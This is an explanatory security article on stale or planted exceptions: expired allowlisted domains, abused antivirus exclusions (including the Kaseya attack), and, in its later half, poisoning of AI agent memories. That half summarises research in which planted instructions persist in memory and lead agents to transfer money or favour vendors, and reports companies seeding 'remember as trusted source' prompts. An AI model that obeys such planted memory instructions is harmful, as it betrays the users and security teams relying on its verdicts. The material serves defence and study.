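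The delay before abuse matters for anyone who plans to check entries. On average, 692 days separated expiry from abuse for the domains on public lists, according to a table in the paper, although the accompanying text puts the gap at around a year. An administrator who looked at a new owner's behaviour after three months would often have found nothing wrong. It may be more useful to detect the change of owner itself, and the researchers built a tool called Alembic to do so. For any given date, the tool compares a domain's records from shortly before and shortly after:

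score = D(addresses) + (1 − p) + ½ D(name servers) + ½ D(contact emails)

D measures how far two sets differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). It equals one minus the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items. The value *p* comes from a statistical test of whether the number of lookups changed, and is close to 0 when a change is unlikely to be chance. Suppose a domain moves from addresses *a* and *b* to *b* and *c*. One of three distinct addresses is shared, so D is 2/3. If *p* is 0.02 and both the name server and the contact email are new, the score is about 2.65 out of a possible 3. A domain whose owner has only changed hosting companies could also score highly, so a high score is a reason to recheck the allowlist entry but doesn't show that anything is wrong.

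In the first half of 2026, the security company Infoblox observed more than 50,000 registrations a day of recently expired domains, nearly a fifth of all new registrations under common top-level domains. Most of the buyers may be legitimate. But *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) points out that some of the continuing traffic to old domains comes from automatic processes such as system updates, with no person present to notice a new owner.

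These rates don't apply to excluded folders, because an attacker needs some access to FS-02 to put a file in one of its excluded folders, while anyone can buy an expired domain for a small fee.

### Kaseya: attackers used a folder that the vendor had asked customers to exclude

Kaseya sells VSA, which service providers use to manage their customers' computers remotely. A small program on each computer, called the agent, receives updates and instructions from a central server. Kaseya required its customers to exclude the agent's folders from antivirus scanning, including the working folder where the agent stores files before running them.

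On July 2, 2021, criminals using the REvil ransomware exploited a previously unknown flaw in VSA servers. Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) describes what happened on each customer's computer:

1. The VSA server sent a malicious update, and the Kaseya agent saved it in the excluded working folder in an encoded form.
2. After a delay, which was about 94 minutes in the sample that Sophos examined, a command tried to turn off most of Defender's protections.
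3. The attackers decoded the file with a copy of a standard Windows tool and ran the resulting program from the same folder.
4. That program placed an old but genuine Microsoft antivirus program in the main Windows folder, next to a malicious library with the name of one that the old program needs. The old program loaded the library, which encrypted the computer's files.

According to Sophos, the exclusions let the attackers install the first program without scrutiny. They mattered less at the end, because the ransomware itself ran from a folder they didn't cover, and several antivirus products detected it. Sophos, which sells one of these products, adds that its protection against file encryption ignores folder exclusions.

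The exclusions probably contributed more on some computers than on others. Where the second step turned off Defender, the attackers hardly needed an exclusion by the time they decoded the program. Where it failed, or where a customer used another antivirus product, the exclusion was still in force. The number of victims therefore doesn't measure the damage that the exclusions did. Sophos counted more than 70 affected service providers and over 350 further organisations, while Varonis, another security company, cited press estimates of about 60 direct Kaseya customers and 800 to 1,500 businesses that depended on them.

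Customers still used the Kaseya agent and it still needed its folder, so the exclusion was not stale in the same way as the Exchange ones. But it was safe only if nobody except Kaseya and its customers could put files in that folder, which stopped being true when the attackers took over the VSA servers. The attackers also didn't need to search each computer for a suitable folder, because vendors usually publish the exclusions they require. In an undated help page, *Anti-Virus and Firewall Exclusions and Trusted Apps*, Kaseya gives the working folder's default location and asks customers to exclude every such folder if a computer has more than one.

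Vendors have a reason to ask for wide exclusions, because customers complain to them if antivirus software breaks their product, but the customer suffers most of the harm if an attacker uses the excluded folder. A narrower exclusion, such as one covering only programs with Kaseya's digital signature, could have helped here. The attackers' program had a valid signature, but it belonged to an unrelated transport company.

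It's hard to say how common such risky exclusions are. Microsoft says that "many organizations" exclude the Exchange folders for performance reasons, but gives no figure. The strictest official position is to have no path exclusions. Under the US Defense Department's configuration rules for Defender, which STIG Viewer (2026) republishes, auditors must verify that the policy for path exclusions is disabled or not configured. A company that runs Exchange can't follow both that rule and Microsoft's advice about Exchange databases.

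### Exclusions that malware adds

Attackers don't have to find an old exclusion if they can write a new one. Microsoft describes unauthorised changes to exclusions as a common technique. Huntress lists three examples:

- GootKit, a program that steals banking details, added a path exclusion through a Windows management interface in 2019.
- WhisperGate, destructive malware that attackers used against Ukrainian organisations in 2022, excluded the entire C drive through PowerShell.
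- Muddled Libra, a criminal group, appears on the list for 2024, but Huntress gives no details of what it did.

Huntress says attackers use exclusions more than it originally thought, but it gives no count, and three cases aren't enough to tell how often this happens.

Turning off Defender completely would give an attacker more freedom, but an exclusion is harder to notice. Defender keeps running, updating and finding other threats, so a dashboard that shows only whether it is active would still look normal. The attacker has to choose how much to exclude. Excluding the whole C drive covers anything they might want to install, but it stands out to anyone who reads the exclusion list. Excluding a folder with a name like "BackupCache" covers less but could easily pass for a legitimate entry.

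Removing malware doesn't necessarily remove the exclusion it added, because the two are stored separately. If the exclusion remains, the folder stays unscanned and the next intruder can use it, so responders have to clean the exclusion list too. Huntress documents how attackers add these exclusions but not how long they remain after a clean-up.

An attacker's exclusion can be difficult to identify on a computer with 30 exclusions, because the list doesn't show which one was added on the night of the break-in. Wiping the computer and reinstalling Windows removes any exclusion that existed only on that machine. But if the attacker added the exclusion to the company's central policy, the rebuilt computer will receive it again with its other settings.

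### Tamper protection and central lists

Tamper protection is a Defender feature that prevents programs, including those with administrator rights, from changing certain security settings. At first it didn't cover exclusions. The security company NVISO tested computers with tamper protection turned on and found that exclusions could still be added locally (*Can we block the addition of local Microsoft Defender Antivirus exclusions?*, 2022). NVISO then turned to a separate setting that stops Defender from merging local exclusions with the central list.

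Microsoft combined the two a month later. Bregman (2023) explains in *Introducing tamper protection for exclusions* that when a company turns on both features and distributes its exclusions through Intune, Defender ignores exclusions from any other source. Malware could still try to add an entry, but the entry would have no effect. The protection covers path, process and extension exclusions, but Bregman doesn't mention exclusions for internet addresses.

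According to Microsoft, the protection works only if the company blocks merging, manages its exclusions in Intune or Configuration Manager, and manages the computer with only one of the two. Many companies use both on the same machine, and Microsoft doesn't support the protection there. An administrator replying to Bregman's post reported that it was off on jointly managed laptops and servers. A company could easily turn on tamper protection and assume that it covers exclusions everywhere, so it's worth checking the registry value that shows whether a particular computer has the protection.

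The change also disrupts companies that manage exclusions in other ways. Bregman warned them that their exclusions would "not work as they did before", and one reader complained that it was causing problems for organisations without Intune. Microsoft recommends blocking local merging for companies that use Group Policy too, but says that Group Policy is more vulnerable to tampering. One possible reason is the trick Huntress described of writing directly into Group Policy's part of the registry.

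Blocking local exclusions doesn't remove a bad entry from the central list. If a company had put the old Exchange exclusions into Intune, tamper protection would have enforced them on every server and prevented a local administrator from changing them. An attacker who took over an Intune administrator's account might also be able to send a new exclusion to every computer at once. The Kaseya attackers did something similar with a different management tool, using trusted servers to distribute ransomware.

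Still, a single central list makes planted entries easier to find. A security team can compare the exclusions on each computer with the list it approved and treat any extra one as suspicious. For FS-02 this comparison might take seconds, whereas deciding whether an approved exclusion is still necessary could require talking to whoever runs the backup.

### Alerts about new exclusions, and lists that nobody can read

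Security products can also raise an alert when someone adds an exclusion. Microsoft's alerts include one for attempts to modify the exclusion list and another for suspicious exclusions. Huntress records every exclusion a program writes to the registry, by any method. It raises an alert for known malicious programs and for suspicious locations such as the whole C drive or the Downloads folder.

Such alerts can trigger only when an exclusion is added or changed. They wouldn't have revealed that the Exchange exclusions had become unnecessary, because administrators had added them deliberately and nobody had changed them since. The exclusion for the Kaseya working folder would also have looked legitimate, because the vendor had asked for it. An attacker who excludes a plausible folder may avoid an alert that triggers only on obviously dangerous ones.

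Attackers may also read the exclusion list to find an existing exclusion, so they don't have to create one and risk setting off an alert. At one time, any user of a Windows computer could read the list. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft makes Defender exclusions more difficult*, Microsoft later restricted this to administrators. Companies can also hide the list from administrators on the computer itself, which Microsoft recommends to stop attackers from discovering exclusions.

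Tenable's *Control whether exclusions are visible to local users* reproduces an industry benchmark's recommendation to hide the list of antivirus exclusions from ordinary users. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must control whether exclusions are visible to Local Admins* (2026) gives the US Defense Department's rules on visibility to local administrators. The page also includes a warning that hiding exclusions doesn't remove them.

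Hiding the list can also help attackers. Huntress found that malware can turn on the same setting after adding an exclusion. An administrator who then queries the list through PowerShell sees no exclusions, and neither does a security tool running with the highest system rights. Huntress noted that defenders could still read the exclusions directly in the registry.

In 2026 Microsoft closed that route on many business computers. Microsoft's *MC1227621* (2026), a February notice to administrators, announced that Defender would stop storing readable exclusions in the local registry. The change applies to computers that get their antivirus settings from Defender for Endpoint through "security settings management", the name used in a revision of the notice (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft planned to introduce the change in March and turned it on by default. Other computers still store readable exclusions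 in the registry.

Microsoft's notice tells administrators to use PowerShell instead, and warns that monitoring tools that read the registry will no longer work on the affected computers. The change makes it harder for an intruder to find existing exclusions by reading the registry. It could also weaken tools such as Huntress's, although they might still detect that something changed, even if they can't read the new value.

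If a computer no longer stores readable exclusions in the registry and someone has turned on the setting that hides them from administrators, neither the registry nor PowerShell will show the list. An investigator would then have to rely on the central console, which shows the exclusions the company intended to send. The computer may have others if the company allows local merging. It therefore makes sense to block merging before hiding the list, and to raise an alert whenever someone turns on the hiding setting without approval.

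Hiding exclusions is also least useful when vendors publish them. An intruder who sees that a server runs Exchange can look up more than 20 folders that the server probably excludes, without having to read any list on the machine.

### Asking for the reason or the author

Suppose an administrator suspects that an old exclusion on FS-02 is stale. Knowing who added it doesn't help much, because even exclusions from a trustworthy source can go out of date, as Microsoft's four Exchange exclusions did. She needs to know what problem occurred without the exclusion and whether it would still occur with the current software versions. If nobody remembers the problem, she may have to remove the exclusion and check whether anything goes wrong.

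If an administrator suspects that an attacker planted an exclusion, asking for the reason could mislead her, because the attacker may have supplied a plausible one. She should instead find out which account and program added the exclusion, and when, and then ask the account's owner whether they did it. An exclusion added at 3 a.m. under the account of someone on holiday is suspicious even if it looks sensible.

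The Kaseya exclusion would have passed both tests in June 2021, because a legitimate administrator had added it and the product still needed it. For a folder like that, a reviewer would also have to ask who can put files there, including anyone who might take over the vendor's update system.

Defender's exclusion list doesn't record who added an exclusion or why, so an administrator has to look elsewhere. The reason may be in a support ticket, or a colleague may remember it. Security logs may show who added the exclusion, but many companies delete those logs after some months, so the record may be gone if the exclusion is years old.

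## How long agent memories last

An antivirus exclusion stays in force until someone deletes it, but it's harder to say when an agent's memory ends. A note that backup.exe is the nightly backup could stay in storage for months without the agent retrieving it. Or an analyst could delete the note but leave behind a second one that the agent had based on it.

### Three ways for a memory to survive

Agents with memory work in sessions. A session covers one task, such as one alert, and the model starts the next session with none of the earlier text except what the memory system supplies. With the backup note, the cycle might go like this:

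1. **Write.** The agent investigates an alert about backup.exe and closes it as harmless. When the session ends, software turns the record of that session into one or more entries.
2. **Store.** The memory system keeps the entries, and may also rewrite them, merge them or link them to older ones.
3. **Retrieve.** When the next alert arrives, the system searches its entries and adds the best matches to the text that the model reads.
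4. **Act.** The model reaches a verdict, which the note may or may not change. The record of this session then goes into memory too.

A memory can therefore survive in three senses: the record still exists, the system still retrieves it, or it still changes what the agent does. An auditor who wants to know how long the list is needs the first measure. Someone who wants to know whether a bad entry is still doing damage needs the third, which depends on retrieval:

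share of later sessions affected = share that retrieve the entry × share of those in which the agent acts on it

If the agent retrieves the backup note for 60% of its alerts and skips its usual searches in a quarter of those cases, the note affects 15% of alerts.

A memory entry that has stopped affecting the agent may start to affect it again. Most memory systems return only a handful of matches, so newer notes can push an old one out of the results. If a clean-up then deletes the newer notes, the old one may return to the top, much as a shadowed firewall rule takes effect again when someone deletes the rule above it.

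### One planted instruction in five memory systems

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured all three kinds of survival for planted entries. The researchers assembled 155 sequences of tasks in general office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In one session, normally the first, they added an attacker's instruction to something the agent read through a tool, such as a document or a message. The instruction might tell the agent to transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel. The attacker did nothing more, and the researchers checked whether the agent followed the instruction in later sessions, when it could reach the agent only through memory.

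In 93 of the sequences, all the tasks came from one area, and each sequence had between 3 and 35 sessions. The table gives the results for these sequences with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and a plainly worded instruction. "Stored" is the share of runs in which the memory held at least part of the instruction after the first session, as judged by a language model. The last two columns are shares of all later sessions.

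| Memory system | What it stores | Stored | Retrieved later | Acted on later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Notes on whole sessions, linked to one another | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | Session records and a network of facts drawn from them | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |
| Letta | A short "core" text that the model always sees, plus searchable archives | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted from sessions | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
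| Memora | Extracted facts, linked to the session records | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |

Four of the five systems stored the instruction almost every time. Mem0 stored it less often, possibly because the model that extracts facts from each session left it out.

The systems differed more in what they retrieved. A-MEM searches notes that can retain much of the original session, so its results usually included the instruction. Graphiti also keeps the original text, but its search returns only the extracted facts. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but the facts it returned didn't include it.

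In sessions where the system retrieved the instruction, the agent acted on it 23% to 24% of the time with four of the systems and 14% of the time with Mem0. Nearly all the difference in behaviour among those four therefore came from how often they retrieved the instruction.

The agent obeyed the malicious instruction in the session where it first read it in only 21% to 25% of runs. With every system except Mem0, the agent had therefore stored some of the instruction without obeying it by the end of that session in at least 73% of runs. A security team that checked only whether the agent had obeyed a malicious document would have recorded most of those attacks as failures.

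The average rate across sessions also doesn't show whether a few agents acted on the instruction repeatedly or many did so occasionally. With Letta, the agent acted on it at least once in 16.7% of runs and in 15.3% of all later sessions, so the few affected agents probably repeated the action in most of their sessions. With A-MEM, the agent acted on it at least once in 45.7% of runs, but in only 21.0% of sessions. A reviewer who checked one session from an affected run would probably catch the problem with Letta but could easily miss it with A-MEM.

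How often an agent acts on a remembered instruction also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with other models, using instructions tuned to each memory system. With Letta and GLM-5.3-Flash, the instruction came back in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15%. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it came back in 72% of sessions, and the agent acted on it in 46%. An old entry that one model mostly ignores might therefore become more dangerous after a model upgrade. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because each run began with an empty memory and used the same model throughout.

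### Whether planted memories fade

Yang and colleagues used another 31 sequences, which mixed tasks from all four areas and had up to 60 sessions, to test how the planted instruction's effect changed over time. With A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, the agent acted on the instruction less often after more than 30 sessions than during the first ten. With Letta, the rate stayed at about 15% throughout, and the system kept retrieving the instruction in more than half of sessions. The researchers attribute this to Letta's core text, which goes to the model every time without a search, so an instruction stored there doesn't have to rank above other memories to reach the model.

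The evidence for the longest distances is limited, because only six of the 31 sequences had 40 or more sessions and the others were too short to show what happens after more than 30. The researchers also don't say whether these runs used the plain or the tuned instructions, so the rates can't be compared directly with those in the table above.

The rates in the mixed sequences also depended on the subject of each task. With A-MEM, the agent acted on the instruction in 22% of tasks on the same subject, such as banking tasks for a payment instruction, but in under 4% of other tasks. A-MEM still retrieved the instruction for 66% of those other tasks, but the agent usually ignored it. A security agent handles alerts all day, many of them similar, so the higher rate may better indicate how often it would act on a planted instruction.

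Memories stored before the attack also made a large difference. In a final set of runs, Yang and colleagues used the same mixed sequences but first filled the memory with 38 to 62 harmless conversations, 48 on average.

| Memory system | Retrieved, empty start | Retrieved, after about 50 conversations | Acted on, empty start | Acted on, after about 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
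| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The systems stored the instruction about as often as before, but retrieved it much less. Letta stored at least part of the instruction in 96% of runs but retrieved it in 8% of later sessions, and the agent never acted on it. When memory started empty, Letta had the highest rate of action. A likely explanation is that the earlier conversations had already shaped the core text, so the instruction rarely entered it. If so, an agent with this kind of memory would be most vulnerable in its first weeks, when its memory is nearly empty.

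A low rate per session can still add up to a serious risk. With Memora, the agent acted in only 5.3% of later sessions after the harmless conversations, but at least once in 45% of runs. An attacker may need just one success, such as getting an agent to close the only alert that would have revealed a break-in.

### Larger memories and direct questions

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested larger memories with a different method. They wrote 1,227 cases, each with some harmless background, one or more planted records, and a later question that the records were meant to corrupt. An attack succeeded if the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted. The cases came in three types:

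- A direct attack used a single false record, such as a notice that a service had moved to the attacker's address.
- A split attack spread the false claim over several records, each of which looked harmless alone.
- A dormant attack used a record that mattered only in certain circumstances, such as an instruction to copy an outside address on the monthly financial report.

For some of these tests, the researchers added 50, 200 or 500 unrelated or loosely related records to two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT (the design from which Letta developed). Going from 50 records to 500 cut the attacks' success rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, depending on the system and model. With 500 records, the attacks still succeeded in 39% to 44% of cases. Dormant attacks succeeded most often, in 44% to 53% of cases.

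These rates are far higher than the ones Yang and colleagues found after harmless conversations, mainly because Gao and colleagues always followed the planted record with a question about its subject. Their rates therefore measure how well an entry works when its subject comes up. Yang and colleagues gave the agent ordinary tasks, many of them unrelated to the instruction, so their rates also depend on how often the subject comes up.

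The backup note's subject would come up every night. A note that names backup.exe and FS-02 would probably remain the best match for an alert about that program, even among thousands of unrelated notes. Natural crowding by other notes therefore protects least against a planted note about a specific program, which is the kind an attacker would want to write.

Searching memories by meaning alone, without also matching words, can make attacks somewhat less successful. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on Mem0. With 500 records, attacks succeeded about 21% of the time when the agent searched by meaning alone and about 39% to 43% of the time when it also matched words. The agent also answered more ordinary questions correctly without word matching. But security work depends on exact file names and addresses, so a security team may have good reasons to want word matching.

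With larger memories, the agents did one to eight percentage points worse on ordinary questions, because useful records were crowded out too.

### Sessions are not days

None of these experiments gives a lifetime in days. An agent in a security operations centre that handled 10,000 alerts a day, one per session, would complete 60 sessions in under nine minutes. An agent that wrote one report a week would need more than a year. If planted memories fade because newer ones compete with them, the alert-handling agent's planted memories might fade within an hour, provided that each session adds something new to its memory.

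The agent in the running example writes ten entries a week and never deletes any, so it would take 50 weeks to reach the 500 records in the largest test by Gao and colleagues. This suggests that a planted note could still be effective after about a year. The comparison is rough because the test filled the memory all at once, so no real agent had worked for a year and nothing the entries described had changed.

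Neither study followed a security agent in an operations centre. To estimate how long memories last there, researchers would need to know when each entry was written, when the agent retrieved it, and whether it changed the verdict. A security team could test whether an entry changed the verdict by running a sample of alerts both with and without it.

### Copies that outlast the original

An old memory can lead the agent to write new ones. Suppose the agent closes an alert because of the backup note, then records in a summary that it has closed 14 alerts on FS-02 as routine backups. The summary is a derived entry. If an analyst deletes the original note, the summary remains and looks like independent evidence that the activity is harmless.

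Yang and colleagues use "persistence" to mean that a later session retrieves the entries written when the instruction first arrived. "Propagation" means that a session retrieves entries that later sessions created, or older harmless entries that the system rewrote to include the instruction. Their results for the plain instruction in single-area sequences show both, as percentages of the sessions that retrieved the instruction in any form.

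| Memory system | Original only | Derived entries only | Both | At least one derived entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3% | 8.0% | 31.7% | 39.7% |
| Graphiti | 81.9% | 5.5% | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Letta | 77.3% | 1.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| Mem0 | 78.1% | 0.9% | 21.0% | 21.9% |
| Memora | 62.4% | 6.6% | 31.1% | 37.7% |

The agent therefore retrieved at least one derived entry in roughly 18% to 40% of these sessions. As a share of all later sessions, that is about 6% with Graphiti to 36% with A-MEM. Derived entries were more common with the tuned instructions, appearing in 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved anything planted. This is expected, because an agent that acts on an instruction more often leaves more records of doing so.

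Deleting only the original entry would probably leave some of the attack in place. But these figures don't measure how often an attack would survive deletion, because nobody deleted anything in the experiment. Deleting the original early would have prevented some of the derived entries, so the figures may be too high. On the other hand, deletion would free a place in the search results, which another derived entry might fill. The agent might also be less likely to follow an instruction that appears in one entry than in several. Yang and colleagues suggest that multiple entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

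Their software also limited copying of the instruction. When a session ended, it stored what the agent had said, done and read through its tools, but not the memories the agent had retrieved. A product that also stored retrieved memories could copy the instruction in every session that retrieved it, whether or not the agent acted on it.

When Gao and colleagues deleted planted records and reran the search, over 90% of the corrupted answers became correct. That is encouraging, but the agents hadn't done any work between reading the planted text and answering, so they had no chance to write further entries based on it.

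Links between entries complicate deletion further. In one Memora run, the search returned 12 facts, none of which contained the instruction. But the system also supplied the session records linked to those facts, and one of those records contained it. An analyst who looked only at the search results would have found nothing to delete.

It would help if the memory system recorded, with each new entry, which older entries the agent had retrieved in that session. An analyst who found a bad entry could then trace and examine all the later entries that might derive from it, directly or through other entries. Many of those entries would be harmless, since an agent often retrieves a memory without using it.

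### Harm without an attacker

Ordinary memories can also cause problems. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that received only harmless material. Some agents handled office correspondence for an invented medical practice, an invented university registrar, or real employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Others were OpenClaw-style agents, which work on a user's computer and store their memories in plain text files.

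In one of their examples, a stale memory entry overrode newer information. An email asked the agent to confirm a postal address and included a corrected ZIP code, but the agent replied with the old code, which it had in memory from earlier correspondence. A security agent could make the same mistake if it received an alert that the company had retired backup.exe but still had an old note in memory listing it as the nightly backup.

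To find out whether such errors become more common as memory grows, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of the memory at different sizes and tested each copy with the same questions, without letting the agent add anything to memory. Counting errors over time would not have isolated the effect of memory size. In the Enron emails, violations rose even for an agent without memory, because the messages became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. For the office agents, the researchers attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the agent answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something it had retrieved.

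Harm caused by memory tended to increase as more material accumulated. Changing the order of the material made little difference, which suggests that the amount and content of the memories mattered more than their sequence. The study doesn't show how common such errors are in practice, because many of the questions were chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot run. With randomly chosen questions, harm was less frequent but still tended to increase as material accumulated.

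A larger memory makes each bad entry less likely to have an effect, but it also contains more bad entries, so the total risk still grows if nobody removes anything. In the test of Mem0 by Gao and colleagues with GPT-5, an attack's chance of success fell from about 68% with 50 other records to about 43% with 500. If 2% of entries are bad, as in the running example, a memory of 50 entries has one bad entry and a memory of 500 has ten. The expected number of bad entries that would work when their subject came up then rises from about 0.7 to 4.3, a smaller increase than the tenfold rise in bad entries.

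### Attempts to plant memories outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant entries in the memories of widely used assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different prompts written for this purpose by 31 companies, based on a review of links in email traffic over 60 days. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites or sent links by email. Clicking a button or link opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Ready-made software for creating these buttons was freely available.

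The companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and Microsoft found no criminals among them. One was a security vendor whose link contained a prompt telling the assistant to remember the vendor as an authority on security topics. That comes close to planting an allowlist entry, because a security agent with that memory might give too much weight to the vendor's claim that a file was safe.

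Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many assistants stored the instruction or how long they kept it. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot could no longer be reproduced. The findings show that people outside laboratories want to plant memories and can easily try, but they include no memory lifetime to compare with the experiments.

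In June, Microsoft (2026) warned that memory lets attackers influence an assistant gradually, whereas without memory they have to succeed with a single prompt. An entry built up this way may not have a single planting date, so deleting everything written during a known break-in would be less likely to remove it.

### Who can see and delete memories

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows users its saved memories and lets them delete memories one at a time or turn the feature off. Microsoft advises people to check the list, remove anything they don't recognise, and consider clearing it after clicking on a suspicious link. This relies on users noticing a problem, but the same report says that they may not realise someone has tampered with their assistant, or know how to fix it if they do suspect tampering.

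Security teams can also search for the links that plant memories. Microsoft provides searches of email, Teams messages and click records for links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". These searches cover at most 30 days. If a memory lasts longer than that, a team may find the memory but not the link that created it, unless the team keeps other records for longer.

A memory in a security agent usually affects the whole team, so it matters who can add one. Microsoft describes its Security Alert Triage Agent as the successor to its Phishing Triage Agent. It listed the same permissions, including the right to manage alerts, for viewing the earlier agent's results and for teaching it through feedback. An analyst who could read the verdicts could therefore also influence future ones, and so could an intruder who took over the analyst's account. A company that wanted more control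 would need separate permissions for reading results and adding lessons, or a second person to approve each lesson.

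## Expiry dates and what renews them

Stricter permissions can keep some bad entries out of an agent's memory, but others will get in. A time limit removes a bad entry even if nobody notices it. With fixed expiry, software removes an entry a set time after its creation, whatever happens in between. With renewal on use, the clock restarts each time the entry matches something, so the entry expires only if it goes long enough without a match. Gradual decay gives each entry a score that falls with time, and tools stop relying on the entry once the score is low.

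### Fixed expiry

In the running example, a security agent writes ten entries a week and one in 50 is bad. If every entry lasts exactly 30 days, close to the 28-day timer in GitHub's Copilot Memory, the list levels off at 10 × 30/7, or about 43 entries. On average, 0.86 of them are bad. Without expiry, the list would contain about 21 bad entries after two years and keep growing. This comparison assumes that the software stops using expired entries, which it doesn't always do.

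A fixed limit applies equally to wrong, stale and planted entries, and an attacker can't extend an entry's life by using it. But the limit does little to reduce the harm an entry causes before it expires. A planted note about backup.exe could last up to 30 days, while the theft it hides might take one night.

The ten entries a week used to calculate the figure of 43 include any replacements for expired entries. On day 31 the backup program still runs, so the alert returns and somebody has to deal with it again. If a company needs 500 exceptions for years, a 30-day expiry would require about 6,100 renewals a year, or 17 a day. At ten minutes each, the renewals would take an analyst about 1,000 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job. A six-month expiry would reduce that to about 170 hours.

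### Renewal on use

Renewal on use avoids most of this work. The note about backup.exe would match every night, and each match would restart its 30-day clock. If the company retired the program, the matches would stop and the note would expire within 30 days, even if the engineer responsible didn't know the note existed. The note would stay active after that only if something else on FS-02 started using the program's name.

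The drawback is that ordinary use can keep an entry alive for a very long time. Suppose matches arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* per day, and the entry expires after *T* days without one. Then:

mean life = (e^(mT) − 1) / m

If an entry matches once a week on average and expires after 30 days without a match, the chance that any given gap between matches lasts more than 30 days is e^(−30/7), or about 1.4%. The entry therefore gets about 72 matches on average before it expires, which takes about 500 days.

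| Average time between matches | Mean life, 30-day clock | Mean life, 45-day clock |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 36 days | 58 days |
| 30 days | 52 days | 104 days |
| 7 days | About 500 days | About 12 years |
| 3.5 days | About 50 years | Over 3,600 years |

If each entry in the running example matched once a week on average, and each match renewed the entry for 30 days, the list would grow to about 720 entries, 14 of them bad, before levelling off.

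Renewal on use tends to remove narrow entries and keep the most permissive ones, because broad entries match more often. An entry for one program might match weekly, whereas an entry for every program on FS-02 might match hourly and never expire.

An attacker can keep a planted entry alive indefinitely by triggering matches deliberately. If each match restarts a 30-day clock, one match every 29 days, or about 13 a year, is enough. Each match raises an alert, but the entry closes it, so no analyst sees the activity that renews the entry. If the entry also covers something employees do every day, their normal work renews it without any action by the attacker.

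### Gradual decay in MISP

MISP is an open-source platform where organisations share indicators of compromise, which are signs of an attack such as a malicious internet address or the fingerprint of a harmful file. An indicator is the opposite of an exception, but it goes out of date in a similar way. An attacker abandons an address, for example, and the internet provider gives it to an innocent customer. Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, proposed this score:

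score = base score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

The base score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much users trust the source and how confident its labels are. *t* is the time since anyone last reported seeing the indicator, τ is the time at which the score reaches zero, and δ sets the shape of the decline. For an indicator with a base score of 80, a τ of 30 days and a δ of 0.5, the score on day 15 is 80 × (1 − 0.5²), or 60. On day 27 it is about 15. A tool that ignored anything below 40 would drop the indicator after 21 days.

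The researchers wanted an internet address's score to stay high for the first hours, while attackers are probably still active, and to drop quickly once defenders have started blocking the address. They considered exponential decay, which is simpler, but it falls fastest at the beginning and they couldn't set its end date separately.

Two of their worked examples don't fit the formula. For the address of a hacked web server, with a τ of seven days, they chose a δ of 0.55 so that the score would halve after 48 hours. With that δ, the score falls only from 80 to 72 in 48 hours. Halving it requires a δ of about 1.8. For phishing links they chose 1.3, where the formula requires about 0.74. Both published values are close to the reciprocal of the correct one, so anyone copying them should check the resulting curve.

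Mokaddem and colleagues based the phishing settings on 583,783 links and then simulated two months of use. Nearly 60% of the removals were correct, and the rest came too early. If the simulation used a δ of 1.3, the scores fell faster than intended, which would have made early removals more common. The lifetime can matter even more than the shape of the decay curve. *Adversary Aware IOC Retention* adjusted MISP lifetimes to the habits of particular hacking groups, which lowered the score of one 18-day-old domain from 64 to 3.25.

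In MISP, a new sighting restores an indicator's base score and restarts its decay, according to *Decaying of Indicators* (2019). This makes sense because a sighting is usually evidence that the malicious address is still in use. A match with an exception shows only that the entry was used, not that the activity is harmless. A scoring system for exceptions would need a separate check before raising the score.

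Decay could still suit agent memory, because the agent could rely on a note less as it aged. At a score of 60, the agent might run a short check before closing the alert, and at 20 it might investigate as if the note didn't exist. MISP leaves decay off until an administrator enables one of the scoring models, according to CIRCL's *MISP and Decaying of Indicators* (2024).

### Microsoft's email allow entries

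Microsoft's email filter sends suspicious messages to quarantine or the junk folder. An administrator who disagrees can add an allow entry for a sender, domain, link or file to the Tenant Allow/Block List ("tenant" is Microsoft's word for a customer organisation). Microsoft has changed the expiry rules for these entries at least twice.

At first an entry typically expired after 30 days, and the filter went back to blocking the same legitimate mail. Microsoft then introduced automatic extensions. If the filter had not yet learned that the item was good, the entry got another 30 days, up to a limit of 90 days after its creation. If the filter had learned, Microsoft removed the entry as redundant. The administrator received an alert when an entry was removed as redundant or because it had reached the limit.

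In 2024 Microsoft moved to renewal on use, where each use of an allow entry restarts the countdown to its removal. *Adding last used dates to Tenant Allow/Block Lists* (Microsoft, 2024) announced a column showing when each entry was last used. *Tenant Allow/Block Lists will support entry removal* (Microsoft, 2024) then announced an option to remove an allow entry 45 days after that date, or 45 days after creation if it had never been used.

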